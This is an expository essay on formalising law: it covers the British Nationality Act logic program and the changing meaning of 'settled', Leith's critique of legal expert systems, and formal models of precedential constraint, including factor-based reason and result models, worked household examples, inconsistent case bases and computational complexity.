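| March 2023 | Probably not a citizen, on the High Court's reasoning | Not a citizen |
| July 2023 | Citizen since birth | Not a citizen |

The answer for the child born in 1999 changed twice after 2001, although only t, the date of decision in the notation c(d, e, t), was different. A program that kept the law exactly as it stood in 1999 would now lack section 50B, which Parliament added 24 years later and which applies to that birth.

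### What a maintainer would have had to change

Suppose someone had kept the program up to date from the start. These are the main events affecting EU workers and their children, with the changes each would have required:

| Date | Event | Change to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *Coomasaru* appears in the law reports | Tell users that permission tied to a job is a restriction |
| January 1994 | *Gal* | Tell users that EU workers are restricted too, or record that the Home Office disagrees |
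| October 1994 | New immigration rules | Add a route by which EU workers can obtain permission to stay indefinitely after four years |
| 2 October 2000 | New regulations and a new Home Office practice | Give users different guidance for births from this date |
| 2006 | Further regulations | Treat EU citizens with a permanent right of residence, normally after five years, as unrestricted |
| 2017 | *Capparelli* | Record a conflicting view of "immigration laws" |
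| October 2022 | The Home Office pauses applications | Warn users about births before October 2000 |
| January 2023 | The High Court rules against Mr Roehrig | Record that his mother was restricted, and review the guidance for earlier births |
| 29 June 2023 | Section 50B | Add a rule that removes the restriction for free movement before 2 October 2000, with effect from 1983 |
| March and July 2024 | Mr Roehrig's appeals fail | Remove any warning that the High Court might be reversed |

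These events would have required changes only to the definition of "settled" or the guidance for answering its questions, not to the three rules for section 1(1). That supports the group's view that a program is easier to maintain when its structure follows the statute.

Some updates to the program would have been simple. Section 50B gives exact dates, so a programmer could encode it in a few lines, though someone would still have to decide whether the parent had been exercising a free movement right. The regulations of 2000 also looked easy to encode, because they listed which EU citizens counted as restricted. But Mr Justice Eyre thought that if he had misread the Act, that part of the regulations was probably beyond the minister's powers. A maintainer who encoded that part would have got the right answer for Mr Roehrig, but from a provision that might not have been valid on its own.

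The maintainer's hardest decision would have come in 1994, when the Home Office was not following the tribunal's decision in *Gal*. A program based on *Gal* would have classified children as not British while officials were accepting them as citizens. If the maintainer had encoded the Home Office's practice instead, the program would have predicted how officials would treat the family, but it would have misstated the law until Parliament changed it retroactively. A program that agreed with the courts would not have helped a family applying for a passport in 1995, and the High Court did not rule on the status of an EU worker like Mr Roehrig's mother until 2023.

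### Leith's critique and the logic programmers' replies

Philip Leith, who had trained in computer science and then moved to a law school, attacked the group's approach long before this litigation. His paper *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986) provoked an argument that reached *The Guardian*. He restated his objections in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), using the rule for section 1(1) as an example.

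Leith's central objection is that law is not a set of agreed rules that can simply be encoded. Lawyers develop positions by opposing one another, and the meaning of a rule changes as they argue over it. He objects that encoded rules are static when "real law is dynamic", and he finds the idea of two lawyers waving their computer printouts at a judge ludicrous. He blames Hart's influence for lawyers' belief that most law is settled. In interviews that he and John Morison conducted, barristers valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules, and one said of licensing law that "every single word of the statute has been defined in various authorities".

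The history of "settled" supports much of this. The programmers thought its definition was concrete, but it turned out to be open to argument, and its accepted meaning changed while its words stayed the same. But a program could still have given the lawyers on both sides of Mr Roehrig's case the same useful output, by setting out what they agreed on and identifying the question that remained. They agreed on his birth, his mother's residence and the rule connecting her status to his, and that indefinite leave to remain would have been enough. Leith's evidence also comes largely from barristers, who deal disproportionately with disputes, so it may understate how much law people apply without dispute.

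Leith also objects to the logic itself. Philosophers have long argued that "if" in formal logic differs from "if" in ordinary language, and he thinks the programmers ignored this. He mistakenly calls their rules counterfactuals. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. The Nationality Act does contain some, such as provisions about people who would have become citizens had they not died, but Sergot and colleagues discussed these separately and found them tedious to encode. Nobody in Mr Roehrig's case disagreed about the meaning of "if". The logical difficulty in *Capparelli* concerned negation, which the programmers had already identified as a weak point.

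Leith's complaint about usefulness is stronger. He argues that builders of legal expert systems never found out what lawyers needed, and that the Imperial College work was meant to promote a view of logic. Bench-Capon and Coenen later conceded much of the point about motive, writing that the work was done primarily to demonstrate the power of logic programming. But the Imperial College group had never promised a finished product, and had tested the program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people.

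Robert Kowalski, the group's leading figure, responded in *The Guardian* in April 1987, and Marek Sergot returned to the argument in 2002. By Leith's account, Sergot's answer was essentially that Leith had been wrong on most or all counts. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, a 1987 paper from the group by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, offered a more specific defence, explaining that an encoded statute is not a usable system by itself. Their ideal was a neutral version of the legislation, to which developers would add whatever a particular user needed. A clerk assessing welfare claims would need official procedures, while an adviser would need to know what kinds of claim had succeeded.

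The researchers who wrote the British Nationality Act as a program accepted the objection that it was unusually small, clear and self-contained. Partly to meet this objection, they turned to welfare legislation that filled some 600 pages and had been amended many times.

Their distinction between the statute and the added material fits section 1(1), whose rules stayed the same while the guidance on restrictions changed. It answers Leith less convincingly, because the added material decided whether Mr Roehrig was British, and the neutral part was also easier to encode.

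The obvious source for that material would have been the Home Office's guidance. Bench-Capon and colleagues had seen the risk of relying on official guidance in their welfare project, where clerks worked from a manual about as long as the legislation. The government amended the manual and the legislation separately, so they could conflict. In nationality law, the guidance conflicted with the law for more than seventeen years, and a program that combined the 1983 rules with that guidance would have repeated the Home Office's mistake.

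## Formal models of how precedents bind

The Imperial College group set aside the problem of simulating legal reasoning. Researchers who took it up have since produced a good reply to the claim that precedent can't be formalised. They specify the limits that a body of cases places on the next decision, rather than trying to write down the rule those cases contain.

A procedure can check whether a proposed decision, on given facts and for a given reason, would contradict any decision in the case base B, but no fixed procedure can compute every future outcome from B. Sometimes only one outcome passes the check, but when both do, the procedure shows that the court is free to choose. Once the court has chosen, its decision joins B, and the same procedure runs on the larger case base.

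### Cases as sets of factors

In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade secrets law. In these disputes, a plaintiff claims that a defendant misused confidential business information. HYPO described cases by dimensions, features that can favour a side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret.

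Its successor CATO, which Ashley developed with Vincent Aleven in the 1990s, used factors. A factor is a type of fact that favours one side, and in CATO it is either present or absent. Researchers still use CATO's list of factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signals of these factors inside language models, shows how exact the definitions have to be. One factor is that somebody could discover the information by reverse engineering (taking the product apart and studying it), and another is that the defendant actually did so.

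*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) lists 23 of the factors, 13 favoring the plaintiff and 10 favoring the defendant. It illustrates the style of argument with *Bryce*, a 1982 Wisconsin appeal in which the plaintiff had taken security measures and won on the question of secrecy. In an imagined later case, the plaintiff has also taken security measures but has disclosed the secret to outsiders, subject to restrictions.

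1. The plaintiff's lawyer cites *Bryce*, because both plaintiffs took security measures.
2. The defendant's lawyer distinguishes it, because the plaintiff in *Bryce* had not told outsiders.
3. The plaintiff's lawyer replies that the restrictions cancel out the disclosure.

A program can find all three moves by comparing lists of factors, but it can't determine whether the restrictions make up for the disclosure, which Bench-Capon and Atkinson leave to the court. HYPO and CATO supplied each side with arguments but did not work out when earlier cases left a court with only one permissible result. John Horty has worked on that question since the 2000s and brings the results together in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025).

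### Two models of constraint

In these models, a case is a triple ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the set of factors present, R is the court's reason (the factors it relied on), and s is the side that won. Every factor in R must be in X and favour s. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out two accounts of how such a case binds later courts.

**The a fortiori model**, also known as the result model, does not use R. A later court must decide for s if the new facts are at least as strong for s as the old ones, meaning that the new case has every factor for s that was in X and adds no factor against s. Mullins connects this model to Goodhart's theory that a precedent's ratio consists of its material facts and its outcome.

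**The reason model** also uses R. A court that decides for s because of R has ranked R above every set of opposing factors present in the case. Let L be all the factors in X that favoured the losing side. For any set U of factors for the loser and any set V of factors for the winner:

U < V whenever U ⊆ L and R ⊆ V

The symbol < means "ranks below", and ⊆ means "is contained in". V may be larger than R because extra factors for the winner can only strengthen its position. The ranking for a case base combines the rankings from its cases, and it is contradictory if U < V and V < U for some pair of sets. A court may make a new decision only if adding it leaves the ranking free of contradictions. If every decision for one side would create a contradiction, the court must decide for the other.

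One real ranking comes from *National Instrument Labs v. Hycel*, a 1979 federal decision from Delaware. The plaintiff's disclosure of information during negotiations favours the defendant, but the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential favours the plaintiff. Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat the case as a precedent for finding a confidential relationship. If the court's reason was the defendant's knowledge, a later court cannot hold that disclosure in negotiations alone outweighs such knowledge.

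The definition reduces to a short test, which avoids checking the many sets that even a few factors can form. A precedent ⟨X, R, s⟩ and a proposed decision ⟨Y, R′, s′⟩ for the other side contradict each other if and only if some set U contains R′ and lies within X, and some set V contains R and lies within Y. Such sets exist exactly when R′ ⊆ X and R ⊆ Y. So two decisions with opposite outcomes contradict each other exactly when each court's reason was also present in the other court's case.

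All this assumes that the existing cases don't contradict each other, though real ones may. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff won one case, but the defendant won a later case that was stronger for the plaintiff.

### The household as a case base

Horty's story about Jo and Jack fits the definitions directly. Suppose that a day without school also counts in favour of staying up, so that later evenings can involve a new factor.

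| For staying up | For going to bed |
|---|---|
| f1: the child is nine or over | g1: dinner is unfinished |
| f2: the chores are done | g2: the homework is undone |
| f3: there is no school tomorrow | |

Emma's case has the factors f1, f2 and g1. Jo let her stay up because of f1. Max's case has the same factors plus g2, and Jack sent him to bed because of g2. Both children had school the next day.

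- **From Jo's decision:** {g1} ranks below {f1} and below every larger set for staying up that contains f1.
- **From Jack's decision:** {f1}, {f2} and {f1, f2} all rank below {g2} and below {g1, g2}.

The two decisions are consistent. Jo's reason was also present in Max's case, but Emma had done her homework, so Jack's reason was absent from hers. If Jack had refused Max because of his dinner, he would have ranked {f1} below {g1}, contradicting Jo's earlier ranking.

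Now consider three later evenings.

1. **Emma has not done her chores or finished her dinner, but her homework is done and she has school tomorrow (f1, g1).** Anyone who wanted to send her to bed could cite only the dinner, which Jo ranked below age. Emma must be allowed to stay up.
2. **A seven-year-old cousin with school tomorrow has finished dinner and done the chores but not the homework (f2, g2).** The only reason for letting him stay up is the chores, which Jack ranked below undone homework. The cousin must go to bed.
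3. **Max asks again on a Friday, with everything else as before (f1, f2, f3, g1, g2).** Neither parent has ever weighed a free morning against anything, so Jack may decide either way.

Under the a fortiori model, the earlier decisions would not decide the first two evenings. Emma's case is weaker than it was the first time because she has not done her chores, and the case against the cousin is weaker than the one against Max because of the cousin's dinner. Under the reason model, the earlier decisions settle both evenings, because Jo did not rely on the chores and Jack did not rely on the dinner.

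On the Friday, Jack can choose either outcome, but he can't give just any reason for it. The three factors for staying up form seven possible reasons, and he may use the four that include f3. The other three consist only of age, chores or both, which he has already ranked below undone homework. If he refuses again, he may cite the homework alone or together with the dinner, but not the dinner alone.

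### How much two decisions settle

With five factors there are 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations. The two precedents divide them like this:

| Factors present | Result under the reason model | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reason to decide either way | 1 |
| On one side only | That side wins | 10 |
| On both sides | Must stay up, because of Jo's decision | 4 |
| On both sides | Must go to bed, because of Jack's decision | 6 |
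| On both sides | Open | 11 |

Jo's case settles the four combinations in which a child aged nine or older has done the homework but left some dinner, whether or not the chores are done or the next day is a day off. Jack's case settles the six in which the homework is undone, the next day is not a day off, and the child is at least nine, has done the chores, or both, whether or not the dinner is finished. Of the eleven combinations still open, eight involve undone homework before a day off. The other three involve a child under nine who has done the homework but left some dinner.

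So the two decisions settle 10 of the 21 contested combinations. Under the a fortiori model, they would settle only five. In this household, knowing the parents' reasons as well as the results doubles the number settled.

How many remain open after that Friday depends on the reason Jack gives as well as on the outcome:

| Jack's decision about Max | His reason | Newly settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
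| Stays up | No school tomorrow | 10 | 1 |
| Stays up | Age, chores and no school tomorrow, taken together | 2 | 9 |
| Goes to bed | Homework undone | 8 | 3 |
| Goes to bed | Homework undone and dinner unfinished, taken together | 4 | 7 |

The first two rows have the same facts and the same result, but Jack's reason differs. If he relies on the free morning alone, he ranks it above the two reasons for bed combined, so every child in the household must be allowed to stay up before a day off. If he relies on all three factors together, he commits the family to very little. Lord Atkin warned in *Donoghue* against stating the law too widely, and these rows show the effect of doing so in numbers. An encoder who recorded the facts and the result correctly but misread Jack's reason could give the wrong status to eight combinations.

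People might also draw more inferences from the ranking than the reason model allows. Suppose Jack lets a child with undone homework but a finished dinner stay up because there is no school tomorrow. The parents have now ranked a free morning above undone homework, undone homework above age, and age above an unfinished dinner. In the reason model, it doesn't follow that a free morning outranks an unfinished dinner, because each ranking has to come from a single case. It would follow if reasons had fixed strengths on a single scale. The parents could still decide either way for a seven-year-old with an unfinished dinner and no school tomorrow.

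### What kind of specification this is

A formal specification, as defined at the start, is a function from descriptions to outcomes. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) connect the reason model to such functions in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*. Each of their functions assigns every description to the plaintiff, the defendant or a third value for cases that could go either way. They prove that a case base is free of contradictions if and only if at least one such function fits all its precedents and obeys the a fortiori requirement throughout.

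In general, many functions fit the same precedents. A complete rulebook for Jo and Jack's household would need an answer for each of the eleven open combinations, so there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible rulebooks. The a fortiori requirement is that if one child may stay up, so may any child with at least the same factors in favour and no additional factors against. Only 92 of the 2,048 rulebooks satisfy it. The two precedents therefore don't fully specify the household's law, but together with this requirement they exclude 1,956 rulebooks, and a program can identify all of them.

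Of the three demands on a specification, this procedure gives up completeness in the ordinary sense, because it sometimes returns "open". In exchange, it does not have to predict how a court will decide when precedent leaves the court free to choose. It can still be wrong if someone has misdescribed a case or if a court overrules a precedent, but it remains correct when a later court decides a question the procedure had marked as open.

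Real areas of law have many more factors than the household example. The 23 factors in trade secrets law form 8,388,608 combinations, although some could never occur. Suppose a plaintiff wins on one factor when two of the ten defendant factors are present. The decision settles every case that has the winning factor and none of the other eight defendant factors. Because this fixes nine factors, it covers one combination in 2⁹, or 16,384 in all. These can include thousands that no court has seen, but they are only about 0.2 percent of the total, and the decision leaves the rest open.

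Bench-Capon and Atkinson narrow the problem by applying precedents to one issue at a time. An issue is a question the court must answer to reach an outcome. In their account of trade secrets law, the plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that the plaintiff kept it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means using the information despite a confidential relationship or obtaining it by improper means. These requirements combine by ordinary deduction, as in the British Nationality Act program, and factors are weighed within each issue.

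The issue of secrecy has three factors for the plaintiff and two for the defendant, the same as in the household example. Bench-Capon and Atkinson expect that in a settled area of law, a few leading cases will be enough for each issue. Some conflicts may not need a precedent. If the plaintiff has waived confidentiality, they consider it obvious that the plaintiff loses on that issue, even if the defendant had once agreed not to disclose the secret.

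Dividing a case into issues also prevents a program from letting strength on one issue make up for failure on another. If the program weighed all the factors together, excellent security measures might seem to compensate for worthless information. The legal test doesn't allow this, because the plaintiff has to succeed on both issues.

### Narrowing rules and ranking reasons

On the traditional view, Jack narrows Jo's rule, subject to the Raz/Simpson conditions, without ranking anything. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that his formal versions of rule-narrowing and the reason model permit exactly the same decisions.

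The short test for contradictions shows why the accounts agree. In the formal version of rule-narrowing, the later court's reason becomes an exception to the earlier rule. A court needs to narrow an old rule only if the old reason is present in the new case. The narrowing fails only if the new reason was present in the old case, because the exception would then cover the old case too. Together, these two facts also produce a contradiction in the ranking. A decision would therefore break the second Raz/Simpson condition exactly when it would reverse a ranking.

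The equivalence matters first because it gives a reason for the Raz/Simpson conditions, which can look arbitrary. Under them, a judge may only narrow a rule, and must preserve the old results, even if the judge thinks a different change would improve the rule more. A court contradicts an earlier judgment about the relative importance of reasons exactly when it violates these conditions.

It also resolves much of the paradox Simpson saw in rules that bind the people who rewrite them. Courts change the rules whenever they distinguish a case, but they only add to the underlying ranking of reasons, unless they overrule a case. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as jointly building a social ordering of reasons, one dispute at a time, instead of creating and modifying rules. McBride's suggestion that Raz's and Lamond's theories permit the same decisions has been proved,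 but only for Horty's formal versions of those theories.

The two accounts lead programmers to store the same law differently. In a database of rules, programmers must edit Jo's rule whenever somebody distinguishes her decision, and after twenty years the rule might have a dozen exceptions. In a database of reasons, they leave Jo's entry as she made it and add Jack's as a new one, so the source of every constraint stays visible.

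The reason model also blocks the rewording that Alexander and Sherwin used against the Raz/Simpson conditions, in which Jack wrote the date of Emma's request into the rule. Jack now has to cite a factor, and the date is not one. For the same reason, he cannot restrict the rule to "girls of nine or over". But the model excludes these restrictions only because whoever drew up the list of factors left out dates and sex. If the list included "the child is a boy" as a factor in favour of bed, Jack could send Max to bed for being a boy without contradicting Jo's decision about Emma.

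### Rereading an earlier court's reason

Besides making an exception, a later decision-maker can narrow a rule by adding a condition that the earlier case met. On the evening when Emma had not done her chores, Jack can't refuse her by citing the dinner. He could instead claim that Jo's first decision depended on both age and chores, since Emma had done her chores that time. The rule would then be "nine or over with the chores done", which no longer covers her. In Alexander and Sherwin's schematic example, a court likewise relies on the absence of a fact that was present in the earlier case.

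Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and argues that appeal courts do use it. His example is the doctrine of common employment, under which workers could not hold their employer liable for injuries that fellow employees caused. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

In the model, restrictive reinterpretation adds to R other factors that were present in the case and favoured the same side. Mullins proved that it can't make a consistent case base inconsistent, and that it never frees a court from a result that the a fortiori model requires. But if courts may do it without limit, they can expand every reason to include all the winning side's factors, which makes the reason model equivalent to the a fortiori model. In the household example, the number of contested combinations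 that the precedents settle then falls from ten back to five.

One response is to treat the absence of a fact as a factor, so that "chores not done" favours bed. Jack could then distinguish Jo's decision in the ordinary way. That seems natural for chores, but Mullins points out that it doesn't work in general. A defendant's bribing the plaintiff's employee helps the plaintiff's case, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant's. Courts may also lack information, and not knowing whether a fact was present is different from knowing that it was absent.

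Horty regards this kind of narrowing as overruling in disguise. Mullins largely agrees, calling it a constrained form of overruling that needs its own justification. He also thinks further limits on when courts may reinterpret a case can keep the two models distinct in practice. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the force of a stated reason depend on how freely a particular court reinterprets its precedents, which the model cannot represent.

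The collapse is still useful in practice because it separates two kinds of result. The five that survive it depend only on the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases, while the other five depend on later courts accepting the earlier courts' reasons as stated. A program that stores both X and R can show a user which kind of result it is reporting.

### Magnitudes

Factors are either present or absent, but many legally relevant facts come in amounts, such as how long someone lived abroad or how many people knew a secret. HYPO's dimensions could represent these amounts. When Horty extended his models to dimensions, a difficulty arose in the reason model even without any reinterpretation.

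Suppose the parents record how many minutes a child spends on chores, and more minutes favour staying up. Emma, who is nine, spent 40 minutes. Jo let her stay up despite her unfinished dinner, and again gave her age as the only reason. The next evening, another nine-year-old has also left some dinner and spent 39 minutes on chores.

If chores were an ordinary factor, the amount would make no difference, because Jo did not rely on chores. If factors have magnitudes, Jack can justify sending the child to bed on the ground that the child spent no more than 39 minutes on chores. That reason did not apply to Emma, who spent 40, so his decision passes the test and the one-minute difference is enough to distinguish Jo's precedent.

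A later court can distinguish a precedent on any magnitude that is weaker in the new case, whether or not the earlier court relied on it. A precedent then binds only when the new case is at least as strong as the old one in every respect, as the a fortiori model requires. Jo's statement that she was deciding on age alone therefore has no effect.

Rigoni proposed an alternative in *Representing Dimensions within the Reason Model of Precedent* (2018) to avoid this collapse, and Horty later revised his own definitions to do the same. One remedy is to give a magnitude a switching point, where it stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. If the switching point for chores is 20 minutes, 39 minutes still favours staying up. Jack therefore can't use it as a reason for bed, and Jo's decision binds him again.

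However, someone has to find the switching point, and courts seldom state it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe the same difficulty with security measures, which favour the plaintiff if they were adequate and the defendant if they weren't. Courts draw the line between adequate and inadequate measures according to what they consider reasonable, and precedents fix it only gradually.

A modeller can avoid specifying switching points, the values at which a magnitude stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other, by recording only which side an increase helps. This is easier because lawyers can usually agree that more disclosures weaken a claim to secrecy, even if they can't say whether five disclosures favour the plaintiff or the defendant. But the model then captures less of what courts have decided.

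Suppose one court held that a secret was still legally protected after disclosure to two outsiders, and another held, on otherwise identical facts, that a secret lost protection after disclosure to ten. Because more disclosures weaken the claim to protection, these rulings settle any such case with two disclosures or fewer, or with ten or more, and leave three to nine open. A ruling on six disclosures would leave only three numbers open, whichever side won. A legislature could have settled them all at once by enacting a number, but courts have to wait for someone to sue, and the next case will probably differ in some other respect as well.

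## What the formal models leave undecided

The reason model determines which decisions a set of precedents permits, but only after somebody has described every case as a set of factors. It also assumes that the precedents are consistent, and it gives no answer when they permit either outcome. More labour or better software would ease some of these limits, but no program could remove those that come from the way precedent works.

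### Who supplies the factors

In 2001, a baseball player hit a record-breaking seventy-third home run into the stands. By custom, a fan who catches such a ball owns it. Alex Popov had partly caught it in his mitt when a mob of fans threw him to the ground. The ball rolled loose, and Patrick Hayashi, who had not been in the mob, picked it up. The lawsuit that followed was *Popov v Hayashi*. Franklin describes its precedents, most of which were about hunting. One held that chasing a fox with hounds gives a hunter no right to it if someone else kills it. Another awarded a whale that had washed ashore to the man who had harpooned it rather than the man who found it, partly because of whalers' customs.

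A program can compare a baseball with a fox only if somebody has described both cases at a suitable level, perhaps as "the pursuer had not yet gained control of the thing". Somebody must also decide whether the mob's violence is a factor, and which side it favours when Hayashi took no part in it. Franklin asks whether people must supply such information or an AI system could find it for itself, and he thinks the scope of automated law depends greatly on the answer. (The judge ordered a sale and split the money equally, an outcome that a model with a single winner cannot express.)

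Even when the list of factors is fixed, somebody must decide which ones are present in a case. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) uses 201 American court opinions on whether police had enough reason to keep holding a motorist they suspected of a drug offence. The data has 18 factors, including nervous behaviour, suspicious answers and one called "Other". Annotators marked a factor as present from the court's own analysis, which a lawyer advising a client before the hearing does not have.

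Modellers also disagree about how to organise factors. Some models put intermediate factors between the basic facts and the issues that a court must decide. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that these play no part in how precedents bind, while Canavotto and Horty argue in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* that they do. Two programmers could therefore agree on everything in a judgment and still encode different constraints from it. In civil-law systems, factors may be the wrong starting point. Araszkiewicz argues that courts there focus on interpreting statutory conditions, and that the interpretation usually decides the case.

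Labelling known factors is a practical problem, and programs may get better at it. They already extract some factors from the text of cases, as *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* notes. Recognising new factors is a problem of principle, because whether the law counts a fact in favour of one side is a legal question. If a programmer adds "has taken out a loan" to the list before a court has ruled on whether a loan helps the recipient of trust property, the programmer is predicting how the court will rule.

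### Cases that precedent leaves open

When precedents permit both outcomes, they don't determine which one the court will choose or which one it should choose. A forecaster could predict the court's choice from the judges' past behaviour, but deciding which outcome it should choose requires a view about what the law is for.

No specification based on precedent alone can avoid this limit, even in principle. A programmer could add a tie-breaking rule, such as one that the defendant wins every open case. The program would then always give an answer, but no court would have to follow the rule.

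*PriCL* (Backes, Bendun and colleagues, 2015), a logical framework for court decisions about privacy, has the same limit. It takes a judge's assessments as inputs, such as that certain information counts as private in certain circumstances, and derives their consequences. Backes and colleagues consider the human trade-offs behind these assessments to be outside what formal logic can capture.

### Precedents that contradict each other

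Under the reason model, a court has no permissible way to decide a new case if the case base already contains a contradiction. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) studies a fix suggested by Horty, which allows a court to make any decision that adds no new contradiction.

Her example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change the country where they pay income tax.

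| Person | Factors for the home country | Factors for the taxpayer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Home country won because of the short stay |
| Mrs B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Taxpayer won because of the job |
| Mr C | Only one month abroad, house at home | Permanent job abroad | Not yet decided |

The two precedents contradict each other because Mr A's case ranks a short stay above a permanent job, and Mrs B's case does the reverse.

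Canavotto proves that the repaired rule forbids a decision exactly when at least one precedent defeats it and none supports it. A precedent defeats a proposed decision if the two contradict each other. A precedent supports it if the same side won, the earlier reason is part or all of the new one, and every factor that favors the losing side now was also present then.

Suppose the court wants to decide for Mr C because of his job. Mr A's case defeats that decision, and Mrs B's case does not support it because she had no house in her home country. The court must therefore decide for the home country. It can give the short stay as its reason because Mr A's case supports that decision, even though Mrs B's case defeats it.

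If Mr C had no house, each outcome would have one precedent for it and one against it, so the court could choose either. Mr A lost on exactly those facts, but because Mrs B later won, his case would no longer settle the matter.

Canavotto also proves that at least one decision is always permissible, so contradictory precedents never impose contradictory duties on a court. Checking a proposed decision takes little computation, at most 1,500 comparisons between pairs of reasons when there are 500 precedents on each side. The need for a consistent case base was therefore a practical limit of the earlier model.

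Real precedents contradict each other. In the data on drug stops, every factor favours the prosecution, yet some courts found enough suspicion when the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, while others found too little when that factor and others were present. Morello and colleagues think some of these conflicts arise because the list of factors treats strong signs, such as a heavy smell of marijuana, the same as weaker ones, such as syringes. Recording the strength of each sign would probably remove some of the conflicts.

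They tested several ways of predicting outcomes from such precedents, repeatedly holding back a fifth of the cases for testing. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to accuracy on each of the two outcomes. In the last column, when a method gives no answer, the program predicts that the prosecution wins.

| Method | Cases answered | Score on those cases | Score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
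| Answer only if all applicable precedents agree | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Count the precedents on each side | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weigh precedents by how often courts followed them | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest (a standard machine-learning method) | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Judging from the coverage figures, about 14 percent of the test cases had no applicable precedent and about 17 percent had precedents on both sides. The strict method did best on the cases it answered, but those were also the easier ones. Across all the cases, the differences between the methods are too small to support strong conclusions. A known weakness of counting precedents is that many weak ones can outweigh one strong one. All these methods predict what a court will do, and an accurate prediction doesn't establish which of two conflicting precedents the court ought to follow.

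### Court rank and date

When precedents conflict, lawyers weigh them by which court decided each one and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) add both factors to a formal model in *When Precedents Clash*, and develop the idea into a full logic in their later *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*. Under their principle, a court should set aside decisions that have lost their authority, then follow the most recent binding decision of the highest court.

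One of their examples involves trade secrets. In every case the plaintiff had taken security measures, and somebody could have reverse-engineered the product.

- **Case 1:** the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders. The plaintiff won.
- **Case 2:** the defendant had obtained the secret by deception. The defendant won.
- **Case 3:** the plaintiff had disclosed the secret, and the defendant had used deception. No court has decided it yet.

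Case 3 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as Case 1 and at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, so the facts alone could support a decision for either side. The next table applies the 2025 model's rules to invented courts and dates in England.

| Courts that decided Cases 1 and 2 | Court hearing Case 3 | Winner of Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal, then High Court | High Court | Plaintiff, because Case 1 has the higher rank |
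| Supreme Court both times, Case 2 later | High Court | Defendant, because Case 2 overruled Case 1 |
| Court of Appeal both times, Case 2 later | High Court | Defendant, because Case 2 is more recent |
| Court of Appeal both times, Case 2 later | Court of Appeal | Plaintiff, because the court may disregard Case 2 |
| Court of Appeal both times, on the same day | High Court | Either side |

The third and fourth rows have the same precedents and the same new facts, but different winners. In the model, the Court of Appeal had no power to depart from Case 1, so it decided Case 2 *per incuriam*. The Court of Appeal may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, but the High Court must still follow them.

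In the last row, neither rank nor date resolves the conflict. Di Florio and colleagues treat decisions from the same day, or even the same week, as simultaneous, because the second court may not have been able to read the first court's reasons. They prove that their principle always gives a single answer if binding precedents exist and those of the highest relevant court have a strict order in time.

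The fourth row also shows where the model simplifies English law. The model infers from the facts and outcomes alone that a court did not know of a binding authority. If the judges in Case 2 had read Case 1 and distinguished it on a fact missing from the list of factors, the program would wrongly classify their decision as a mistake. Under its 1944 rules, the Court of Appeal may also choose between two of its own conflicting decisions, so it would have more freedom than the model allows.

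A more recent decision is not always stronger. According to Araszkiewicz, lawyers in civil-law systems may challenge an old decision as obsolete or a new one as not yet well established.

A modeller could correct most of these defects with better records and more detailed rules. The UK Supreme Court's power to overrule itself is a problem of principle. In the 2024 model, the court must follow its own decisions unless the description of the new case includes a marker allowing it to depart from them. In the 2025 model, its own decisions never bind it. Neither model determines when departure would be right, so a person has to supply that judgment or the model has to leave it out.

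### The cost of checking

A case base can be fully described and still be expensive to search. In *PriCL*, a judge's assessment has the form "in these circumstances, this counts as true". Leaving aside the ranks of courts, the framework permits an action if somebody can find a set of earlier assessments that meets three conditions:

1. The new case satisfies the circumstances of every assessment in the set.
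2. Together with the facts, the assessments imply that the action is legal.
3. The assessments do not contradict the facts or one another.

The obvious method is to try every set of assessments. Twenty relevant assessments give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets, and each additional one doubles the number.

Backes and colleagues proved that this much computation is hard to avoid if the cases are written in propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of that size, and in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, involve deciding whether some choice of X makes a formula φ(X, Y) true for every Y. Testing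 permission is complete for this level, meaning that it belongs there and is at least as hard as every other problem there.

To prove that it is at least as hard, the researchers translate any question of this form into case law. For each variable x in X, they create one case holding that x is true in all circumstances and another holding that it is false. They create no cases about Y, and then ask whether the case law permits φ.

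Suppose one court has held that addresses are private and another that they are not. Let φ be the statement "addresses are not private, or the customer did not object". Under the second decision, φ is true whether or not the customer objected, so the case law permits φ. If only the first decision existed, φ would be true only if the customer did not object. No case settles whether the customer objected, so the case law would not permit φ.

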